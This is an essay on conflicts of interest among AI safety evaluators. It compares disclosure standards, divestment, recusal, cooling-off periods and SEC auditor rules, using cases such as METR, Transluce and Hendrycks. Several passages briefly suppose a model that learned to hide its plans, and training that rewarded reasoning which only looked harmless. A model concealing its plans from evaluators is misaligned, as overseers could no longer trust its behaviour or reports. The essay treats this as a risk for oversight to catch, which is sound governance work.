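The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has compared specialists' and generalists' forecasts about AI itself. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the rest were specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, in subjects that included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

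*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed their forecasts online in separate groups. Finally, the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants had incentives to do well and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

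The two groups still disagreed widely after all this discussion. The typical specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. People who distrust AI researchers could see the lower figure as the view of skilled judges whose careers don't depend on AI, while people who trust them could see it as that of outsiders who had not understood the technology.

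By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four of the questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
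| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This supports the expertise objection, because clever and careful people without specialist knowledge were badly wrong about how fast AI would improve. But the four outcomes are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and someone who failed to foresee that would probably get all four wrong.

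The specialists had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more. So the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate only in the one where progress was fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

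AI specialists have done worse than generalists in other contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised forecasts of AI test scores in 2021 and again for 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress both times, and experts in the second contest underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In a later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the typical expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

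The tournament can't show who is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. The tournament also didn't compare people with and without financial stakes, since both academic specialists and superforecasters may or may not own AI shares. But it does suggest that general education is a poor substitute for specialist knowledge or forecasting skill. A sample of educated members of the public did about as badly as the least accurate 3% of participants.

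### Letting conflicted experts inform the decision

Barring AI company staff from public debate about safety, as a few critics want, would exclude many of the people who know the most and prevent companies from answering false accusations. A milder approach is to let experts with conflicts of interest explain the evidence and leave the judgment to others.

The FDA has separated informing from deciding by granting limited waivers, which allow a member to join the discussion but not to vote. Some official panels on AI also separate the two. In a review of a new model, the developer's engineers could explain how they trained it and answer questions, and people without ties to the company would then decide whether the evidence was good enough. Being the best source on what happened in training doesn't give the engineers special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

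However, someone who loses their vote can still influence the decision. An engineer who chooses which results to present may affect it more than any single voter. As Li's reviewers show, the same person can be both the best informed and the most biased, and a panel that knows little about the subject can't easily tell whether that person's advice reflects knowledge or bias.

Decision-makers therefore need enough knowledge to ask awkward questions, and someone to challenge the engineer's account. An expert from a rival company would have the knowledge and an opposing interest, but no developer would want to share its secrets with a competitor. A former employee or an embedded evaluator is a more realistic choice. In the hidden-plans case, such a person would know to ask whether the training had rewarded reasoning that looked harmless.

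Another compromise is to choose experts with ties to several companies, since FDA members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias. This might work for comparing different companies' models, but it would work badly for a question that affects the whole industry, such as whether governments should slow down AI development. A person with shares in every leading company would lose money on all of them if development slowed.

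A panel could also combine specialists' and generalists' judgments. In the institute's tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Members could write down their own estimates before hearing each other's views, so that a confident engineer doesn't persuade everyone at the start. Combining the estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

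It would also be easy to test whether reviewers know enough. Before each major release, they would predict the new model's scores on several benchmarks, and anyone could later compare their predictions with the results and with a simple continuation of the existing trend. The trend is hard to beat, and individual participants in the tournament failed to do so. A reviewer with no stake who kept predicting much too little progress should have less say about what the next model will be able to do. Her record would be little evidence of whether she was right about extinction, and she might still be the best person to judge whether a company had followed its own safety rules.

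## Disclosure: what researchers must declare and what the forms miss

Organisations that worry about conflicts of interest usually try disclosure first, because it takes little effort and nobody has to give anything up. The researcher declares a tie and carries on with the work, and readers decide how much to discount the result.

### How a disclosure rule works

Anyone who writes a disclosure rule has to decide which ties count, whose ties count, how far back to look, how large a tie must be, who sees the declarations and who checks them.

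Most disclosure rules focus on money. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) acknowledges that "other personal considerations" can compromise a researcher's judgment, but it requires staff to avoid or mitigate only financial conflicts. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has broader rules, which many medical journals follow. Authors must declare jobs, fees, grants, patents and shares, and the ICMJE's standard form ends with a question about any other interest, financial or not.

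Some rules also cover relatives. The *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* of ETR, a health nonprofit, counts the holdings of a partner and dependent children together with the employee's own. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020) covers everyone in the employee's household and some people outside it.

Disclosure periods vary widely. The ICMJE form covers the previous 36 months, except for support for the study itself, which has no time limit. The scientific journal PNAS uses 48 months. Nested Knowledge's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, from a company that makes software for reviewing medical literature, goes back only 12 months. A researcher who stopped consulting for an AI company 40 months ago would have to declare the work to PNAS but could leave it off the ICMJE form. ETR also counts payments that an employee expects over the next 12 months.

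Both ETR and Nested Knowledge set a threshold of $5,000, so researchers don't have to declare trivial ties. However, Nested Knowledge requires them to declare holdings of any value in companies that are not publicly traded. Under a rule like this, an evaluator would have had to declare a single Anthropic share before the company's listing in November 2026, but could now own almost $5,000 worth without declaring it.

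Journals publish what authors declare, but other organisations keep declarations internal. At Coefficient Giving, the legal team reads them and considers how strong each tie is and whether someone else could reasonably do the review. Internal declarations can reveal more, because people may tell a lawyer about a romantic relationship that they would never disclose in print. But outsiders can't see these declarations, so they have to trust the legal team's judgment.

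Usually nobody checks whether a declaration is complete. Medicine has a partial remedy. American drug and device makers must report most of their payments to doctors, and the government publishes these reports in a database called Open Payments, so anyone can compare them with what a doctor declared in a paper. AI companies have no similar duty to report what they pay researchers.

### What AI evaluators promise to declare

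AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about themselves. Its main requirements on conflicts of interest are these:

- **Control.** The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Payment.** The evaluator's fee must not depend on the results.
- **Equity.** Evaluators must disclose direct shareholdings, including those of partners and dependants, and any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
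- **Employment.** Evaluators must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- **Policy.** Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.

The people who apply AEF-1 also helped write it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the standards its staff contributed to, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, says it co-developed the standard. This is a form of self-review, although few other people know enough about the work to write such rules.

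Members can go further than the standard. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report whether it received funding. Transluce requires employees, board members and supervised contractors to report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee a public evaluation of a particular system. It publishes relevant information with the results, including whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given Transluce money. Its policy doesn't list the ties that staff must report, so someone has to decide whether a recent job or a close friendship counts.

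METR's broader test, which Bak-Coleman borrowed, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Those details include what each person with a tie contributed to the assessment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's test for the appearance of a conflict also uses the standard of a reasonable person who knows the facts, but it applies only if a decision is likely to affect the finances of someone close to the employee. METR's test has no such condition, so it can cover a friendship with no money at stake.

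METR has disclosed in a report that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to AI company staff, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted company staff. Gyges (2026), who quotes the report in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the statement understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted. A general statement like METR's also doesn't tell readers whether the person who judged a particular safety argument is a friend of the person who wrote it, which METR could disclose without naming anyone.

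| Rule | Ties it covers | Whose ties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's specific questions | Control, payment, shares, employment | The evaluator and its staff on the evaluation; for shares, also their partners and dependants | Employment during the evaluation only |
| Transluce | Potential conflicts, without a list | Staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee the evaluation | None stated |
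| METR's test | Anything that would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | Staff working on the assessment | No fixed limit |
| ICMJE form | Money, shares, patents, positions, other interests | The author; for payments, also the author's institution | 36 months |
| PNAS | Competing interests | The authors | 48 months |

### The gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his map of the evaluators' connections, people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He responded on 3 December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) calls the standard "Swiss cheese". He complains that almost all of its 39 references are about AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest.

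His clearest example is employment. The checklist covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but has no question about someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer. He contrasts this with PNAS's 48 months and gives three cases:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job.
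- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- An evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job took part in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The checklist records "No" for simultaneous employment.

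The "No" was correct because someone who is discussing a job doesn't have it yet. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR seems to have declared them even though no question on the checklist required it. A less open evaluator could have truthfully answered "No" and left the discussions out.

None of these cases shows that anyone's judgment suffered. Evaluators need people who have recently worked at AI companies, but a question about recent jobs wouldn't stop METR from hiring them. It would only let readers know about those jobs, so the shortage of experts is no reason to leave the question out.

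Bak-Coleman's second complaint is about competitors. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating, which also doesn't cover a rival's stake in the evaluator.

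The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small stake may give it none. The tie could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI or make no difference. OpenAI chose Goodfire even though a developer would be expected to worry about a rival's investment. Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule from two American heart associations. Experts who write their treatment guidelines can discuss a product if they have ties to the maker of a competing one, but they can't vote on the related recommendations. SecureBio's own rule covers some ties to rivals, because it forbids control by any AI developer, including competitors of the one it is assessing.

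The AEF-1 checklist also leaves out some relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. The standard counts a partner's shares, but no question on the checklist covers a sister's. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back after a harsh report. He depends on a charity, and his family had asked its founder to invest in the company. The checklist has no specific question about that worry or his tie to the charity.

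Disclosure can't do much about evaluators' interest in future access. Nearly every evaluator wants the company to invite it back, so declaring this would tell readers little. Publishing how easily the company can end the arrangement would be more useful.

METR publishes a list of its donors and no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the list doesn't show which of the remaining donors own AI shares. Evaluators could ask each large donor whether they hold a substantial stake in an AI company, and publish the answer. Some donors may refuse, or may have already moved their shares into a charity, but readers would still learn more than they do from a list of names.

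In the Forum's defence, the standard's full title describes its conditions as minimum ones, and it has a general requirement to disclose any potential conflict "relevant to the evaluation". An honest evaluator would read that as covering job talks and a sister's shares, and Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would catch them. But the experiments on auditors and advisers found that people are poor judges of their own bias. An evaluator who feels sure that a job offer hasn't influenced her may sincerely think it isn't relevant and leave it out, whereas a specific question would require her to declare it.

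### One evaluator under five rules

In another invented example, an evaluator is testing a model from a large, publicly traded developer. She worked for the developer until ten months ago and kept no shares. It has offered to rehire her at $400,000 a year, and she expects to start in three months. Her husband owns $3,000 of the developer's shares and her brother owns $200,000. Her organisation's main donor has invested $50 million in a rival developer.

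| Tie | AEF-1's specific questions | Transluce | ICMJE form | ETR | METR's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her old job | No | Left to judgment | Yes | No | Yes |
| The job offer | No | Left to judgment | Only as an "other" interest | Yes | Yes |
| Her husband's $3,000 | Yes | Left to judgment | Only as an "other" interest | No | Probably not |
| Her brother's $200,000 | No | Left to judgment | Only as an "other" interest | No | Probably |
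| The donor's stake in a rival | No | No | The donor's name at most | No | No, because it covers only staff |

PNAS's 48-month window would also cover her old job. AEF-1's questions would reveal only her husband's shares, which are probably the least important of the five ties. If the share price fell by 6%, he would lose $180, while the job she has been offered is worth $400,000 a year. ETR's rule covers the offer because it counts expected income, so a form can cover job offers without asking anyone to guess what a reasonable outsider would think.

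METR's test does best, but its wording doesn't cover the donor's stake, and METR's own staff have to imagine what a reasonable outsider would think. Someone who has spent years among AI company employees may consider a friendship or a job offer ordinary when a retired judge would not. METR could easily check its staff's judgment by showing a few outsiders the full details in confidence and asking how much less they would trust the result.

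None of these rules reveals the donor's investment. A short form would cover the important ties in the example if it combined METR's test with specific questions about the last four years, job talks, close relatives and large donors' holdings.

### Showing the authors' interests to peer reviewers

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a declaration can tell readers. The paper, which was peer reviewed at the research institute RAND, ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack, based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts.

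Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The disclosure statement identifies the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including specifications for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author, Everett Smith, declares that the chapter on AI agents could help his start-up, which makes tools for monitoring them.

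With this information, a reader can check the rankings, where red-teaming specifications came second for cost-effectiveness and auditing protocols seventh for importance. The experts did the ranking, which offers some protection against bias, but the people who design an interview can influence its results. Readers would not have known which results to check if the paper had disclosed only that three authors worked for Irregular.

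The statement has no entry for Nicole Nichols, who works for Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products. The first page lists her employer, but readers have to work out which recommendations might benefit the company.

RAND gave the full statement to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the organisations affected. It asked them whether any part of the method could favour the authors' interests, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. According to the paper, research shows that reviewers examine a study more closely when they know about the authors' conflicts of interest.

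In a large trial, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose whether to show authors' ICMJE declarations to people reviewing 1,480 papers for an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers who saw the declarations rated the papers' quality about the same as those who did not, even when the authors had declared conflicts.

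RAND's specific questions may matter more than the declaration. In the motorcycle experiments, telling people about bias did not help, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did. RAND's reviewers had a similar task, but looked for weaknesses in someone else's work. An AI evaluator could copy this by asking an outside reader to look for places in the draft that each declared tie might have influenced.

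### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them written suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the people advised by the second group knew about this incentive. The table gives approximate averages.

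| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16 | $20 | $24 |
| Final guess | $14 | $17 | $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for those who did not. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, so the final guesses were higher than they were without disclosure, which left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

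The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that giving fair warning permits them to be biased. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a 2011 follow-up, found evidence for both.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for AI evaluations. Its advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they gave only a number, while a good evaluator publishes evidence that others can question. The experiment applies better when much of the evidence is secret and readers must take the evaluator's word. An evaluator who has declared her ties in a long appendix may then feel entitled to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

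Disclosure can also put pressure on people receiving advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice. Rejecting it could look like an accusation or a refusal to help the adviser. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A parliamentary committee could therefore have its own staff circulate a witness's ties before a hearing, and let members reach their conclusions after the witness has left.

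Readers may also discount good work too heavily. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial, even when the trial was rigorous. Some discount makes sense given the evidence on industry sponsorship. But evaluators with ties to companies gain little by being careful if readers treat their careful tests like careless ones because of those ties.

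Disclosure seems to help most when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice. Likewise, an evaluator who knows her report must disclose any job talks with the developer may postpone them until after publication. This works only if the disclosure rule covers job talks and she knows about it before the company approaches her.

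## Divestment, recusal and cooling-off periods

Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. To do that, a researcher has to sell the shares or leave the job that creates it. If she can't, she can stay out of the decisions it affects or wait until it has weakened. All of these are harder than disclosing the conflict, and sometimes the work suffers too, because the person who steps aside is the one who understood it best.

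### Selling shares in a private company

Shares in a private company are not publicly traded, and the company usually decides when shareholders may sell. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, had equity in OpenAI from her earlier job there. She sold all of it to limit any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, but later than she wanted, because she had only occasional opportunities to sell. Barnes says OpenAI also did not allow her to donate the equity, put it into a charitable fund or give it to another employee.

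She could not sell, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The pledge reduced her personal stake, but the charities would still have received more if OpenAI prospered. It was a reasonable stopgap until she could sell. Selling shares, however, does not change confidentiality agreements or the companies' informal power over researchers, which Barnes lists among the main things that discourage criticism.

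The British government dealt with the delay differently when it chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, later the AI Security Institute, in June 2023. Hogarth owned stakes in four companies within the taskforce's scope. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register published by the science department (DSIT), he sold his shares in three of them (Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera). He also sold his stake in Faculty, which the department considered out of scope.

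The sale price was the shares' value on the date he became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 on that day and £300,000 when the sale went through, he would receive £100,000. So nothing he did as chair could increase what he would receive for the shares, even while he still owned them. For the fourth company, Stability AI, he arranged not to profit personally from his shares. An evaluator whose shares are locked up could sign a similar agreement, but someone would have to take on the risk that the price falls, and a company as strict as OpenAI was with Barnes might not allow it.

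Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, and out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. In announcing his appointment, the UK government promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed. The published terms are unusually detailed, but the register does not fully list the holdings that the department judged irrelevant, so outsiders have to trust that judgment.

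### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Divestment is most effective before the work starts. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had helped draft the bill. On 19 July Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly three days earlier. Its tools seemed well suited to producing the audit data the bill would require.

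Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. If it stayed out of auditing, the bill might have brought it little direct business, but could still have helped it sell safety tools by making developers more anxious about safety.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to Hendrycks, puts the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Any valuation of such a young company is rough, but he probably made a large sacrifice. He divested before the governor vetoed the bill in September, as Fortune (2024) reported, but after the bill was drafted, so critics could still ask whether his plans for the company had influenced the text.

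Hendrycks avoided this problem when he joined Elon Musk's xAI as a safety adviser. He told TIME that he had no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year. Refusing the money is simpler than giving it up later, but it suits only people with another income. It also doesn't remove the job's other attractions, such as access to the company's leaders.

### Whether index funds matter

Many people own AI shares without choosing them, through a pension or an index fund. Open Philanthropy did not apply its rules on personal investments to index and mutual funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets financial auditors invest in a diversified fund that owns a client's shares, as long as they and their families own no more than 5% of the fund. If the fund is not diversified and has at least 20% of its money invested in the client, the SEC treats the auditor's stake in the fund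 as a direct investment in the client, which it forbids.

This distinction is sensible because an evaluator with savings in a broad fund has very little to lose from a harsh report on one developer. If she instead had $100,000 in a specialised AI fund with 25% of its money in that developer, a report that lowered the developer's share price by 6% would cost her $1,500.

Broad funds matter more when the question affects the whole industry. Suppose she has the same $100,000 in a broad fund with 30% of its money in AI companies, and she is advising a government on a pause in AI development that would halve those companies' value. She would lose $15,000. Banning advisers on such questions from holding broad funds would exclude too many people, so it is probably enough for them to declare large holdings.

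### Recusal at Open Philanthropy

An evaluator can't sell a friendship or a marriage, so she has to stay out of decisions that affect the other person. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published a summary of how this worked for the staff who investigated grants:

1. The investigator lists relatives, partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with her grants.
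2. She updates the list at least once a year, and ideally whenever a new conflict arises.
3. The legal team reads it, consults the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and draws up a shorter list of "material conflicts".
4. The team chooses a remedy for each of these. She may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, or an independent reviewer may have to evaluate it, or she may have to withdraw altogether.
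5. At the start of each investigation or renewal, she makes sure that her manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

Staff had good reason to declare conflicts, because declaring too much never counted against them and hiding a conflict could count as poor performance. The independent reviewer is a useful compromise, since the organisation can still use the investigator's knowledge of the applicant without relying on her judgment alone.

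The choice of remedy depended partly on whether anyone else could do the review. Small fields have fewer alternative reviewers, so the remedy is likely to be milder there than in a large field, even if the tie is just as strong.

### When the head of an organisation has the conflict

Recusal relies on someone else being free to decide. A grant investigator can hand a file to a colleague, but if the head of an organisation steps aside, the decision usually goes to people who depend on the head for promotion and know what the head would prefer.

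Matt Clifford became the founding chair of ARIA, Britain's publicly funded agency for ambitious research, in 2022, and was still its chair when he took a job at Anthropic in 2026. MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* reports that Anthropic said he would recuse himself from any matter involving the company. ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that, according to Anthropic, ARIA's executives handled the commercial discussions with outside lawyers, and Clifford took no part in them and could not see them.

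Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the overlap between Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic a clear conflict of interest. The government had approved safeguards, but Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, five days after Parliament took an interest. He said he did not want his new role to become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

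None of these reports suggests that Clifford favoured Anthropic, but it is hard to say which decisions a chair in his position should avoid. Suppose an agency's board makes 40 decisions a year. Three concern Anthropic directly, and another 15 affect it indirectly, for example by funding a rival's research or a cheaper kind of chip. A chair who sits out only the three still takes part in 15 decisions that affect his employer, but sitting out all 18 leaves the board without its chair for nearly half of its decisions.

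Staff recusal can't remove a funder's interests either. An Open Philanthropy investigator with no ties of her own would still have known that the money she was giving away came from Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. A board could send the most sensitive decisions to outsiders whom neither the head nor the funder appointed. If such decisions come up every week, the head should probably give up one of the two roles.

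### The rules for American auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission’s Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) turned the act into detailed rules and explained the reasons for them.

| Rule | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit leave after five years and stay away for five. Other senior audit partners leave after seven. | New people take a fresh look at the accounts |
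| Hiring limit | A firm can't audit a company if a recent member of its audit team has taken a senior financial post there. | The former auditor's knowledge of the firm and friends in it could weaken the audit |
| Banned side services | The firm can't also do the client's bookkeeping, valuations, legal work or several other jobs. | Auditors should not check their own work, act as the client's managers or argue its case |

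The SEC's limit on companies hiring their auditors requires a one-year cooling-off period, but the wait can be longer because the audit firm must first complete a full annual audit without the person. In the SEC's example, an auditor who last worked on a company's accounts in March 2003 could not take a senior financial post there until March 2005 without the firm losing the company as a client. Anyone who worked ten hours or less on the audit is exempt, except the two main partners.

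The ban on side services still allows auditors to test a client's financial controls and recommend improvements, but not to design or install the controls. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. An evaluator who tells a developer that its monitoring misses certain attacks could still review the monitoring the following year, but one who built the monitoring system could not.

The SEC had to balance independence against expertise. It first proposed requiring firms to rotate almost every partner on an audit. PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that for one large client this would mean replacing 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rule exempts specialists, such as tax and valuation experts, because they are scarce and have little regular contact with the client's managers.

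Some of the rules still proved too broad, so in 2020 the SEC narrowed them to focus on ties more likely to affect an auditor's judgment. Its examples of the problem included a partner still repaying student loans she had taken out before joining her firm. Large companies also complain that the rules leave them little choice of auditor. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that one company's audit committee chairman told the SEC that the company had no choice at all. The SEC is reviewing the rules but denies that it plans to weaken them.

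### Waiting periods for AI evaluators

The SEC's hiring limit would need to be changed for use in AI. It penalizes the audit firm, so a client can disqualify its auditor by hiring someone from the audit team. Companies can find another accounting firm, but there are few AI evaluators, and a developer might welcome losing the toughest one. A safer rule would make the evaluator's employee wait before taking the job, or keep them out of the developer's dealings with the evaluator for a year after they join.

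In AI, people also often move from a developer to an evaluator, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. A one-year wait would keep him from judging Anthropic's models until the second half of 2027, when much of his inside knowledge would be out of date. A shorter wait might be enough for general questions about Anthropic. But he should never review a safety argument that he helped to write, however long he waits, because he would be judging his own work.

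Without a published waiting period, a past job can disqualify someone unexpectedly. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that Collin Burns lost his post as director of CAISI, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. With a fixed period, both sides would have known in advance whether he was eligible.

A cooling-off period should start only when someone has fully left their previous employer. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden administration while Georgetown University kept paying his salary, which the government reimbursed. His centre at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, staff loans usually work this way. But a person on loan may expect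 to go back, so the tie is more like a current job than a past one.

### Which auditors may own shares

The SEC's rules cover financial audits, not tests of AI models. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. He has an obvious interest in such rules, but he is probably right about the incentive.

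*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company and disclose any indirect interest, such as a stake in a fund that owns its shares. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because many experts own equity in frontier companies and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for moves between auditor and company in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many people, recent company employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, and the auditors would have to justify the exception publicly.

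Many of the paper's authors are employed by organisations that do this kind of work, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. They therefore have an interest in rules that make hiring easier, but they also know how few candidates there are.

The SEC bars the audit firm, everyone on the audit team and their immediate families from any direct investment in the client. A new auditor must sell any such investment before signing the contract or starting work. The SEC exempts specialists from rotation, but not from this ban. That makes sense, because the firm loses a specialist's knowledge of the client when she rotates off the audit, but not when she sells her shares.

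The AI proposal is weak because the lead auditor may not be the person whose judgment matters most. In an invented example, a former employee of the developer earns $30,000 for three weeks' work on an audit. Only she understands the training method well enough to say whether the model could have learned to hide its plans. She still owns shares in the developer, and a warning from her would lower their value by $96,000, more than three times her fee. The lead auditor owns no shares but can't tell whether her reassurance is sound.

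Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They say this could happen under any rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits. Signing gives a lead auditor a reason to ask more questions, but not the knowledge to judge the answers.

The shortage of experts is a good reason to let shareholders take part, but only those who can't sell their shares. The paper notes that former employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice, and Barnes's experience supports this. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell until spring 2027. These shareholders could explain how the company trains its models and answer questions, while a specialist without shares, perhaps from a university, checks their answers.

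A specialist who can sell her shares should have to do so before she starts work. Some specialists would refuse, especially if they expected the price to keep rising, and an auditor could offer them a higher fee to make up for the lost gains. The six companies now hiring auditors under the White House accord could require this in their contracts with auditors without waiting for a law.

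## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

If developers choose and pay the evaluators of their models, the evaluators have a reason to please them. Rules about personal holdings cannot remove that reason, because an evaluator whose staff have sold their shares and served their cooling-off periods may still need the developer's next contract.

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, prohibits fees that depend on the results. This stops a developer from paying more for favorable results, but not from hiring someone else next time. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays an evaluator a fixed $400,000 to test each new model, and $100,000 of that is profit. The developer releases four models a year, so keeping the work for three more years would earn the evaluator $1.2 million in profit. If a harsh report lowers the chance of keeping the work from 90% to 50%, the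 evaluator's expected profit falls by $480,000, almost five times its profit on the test.

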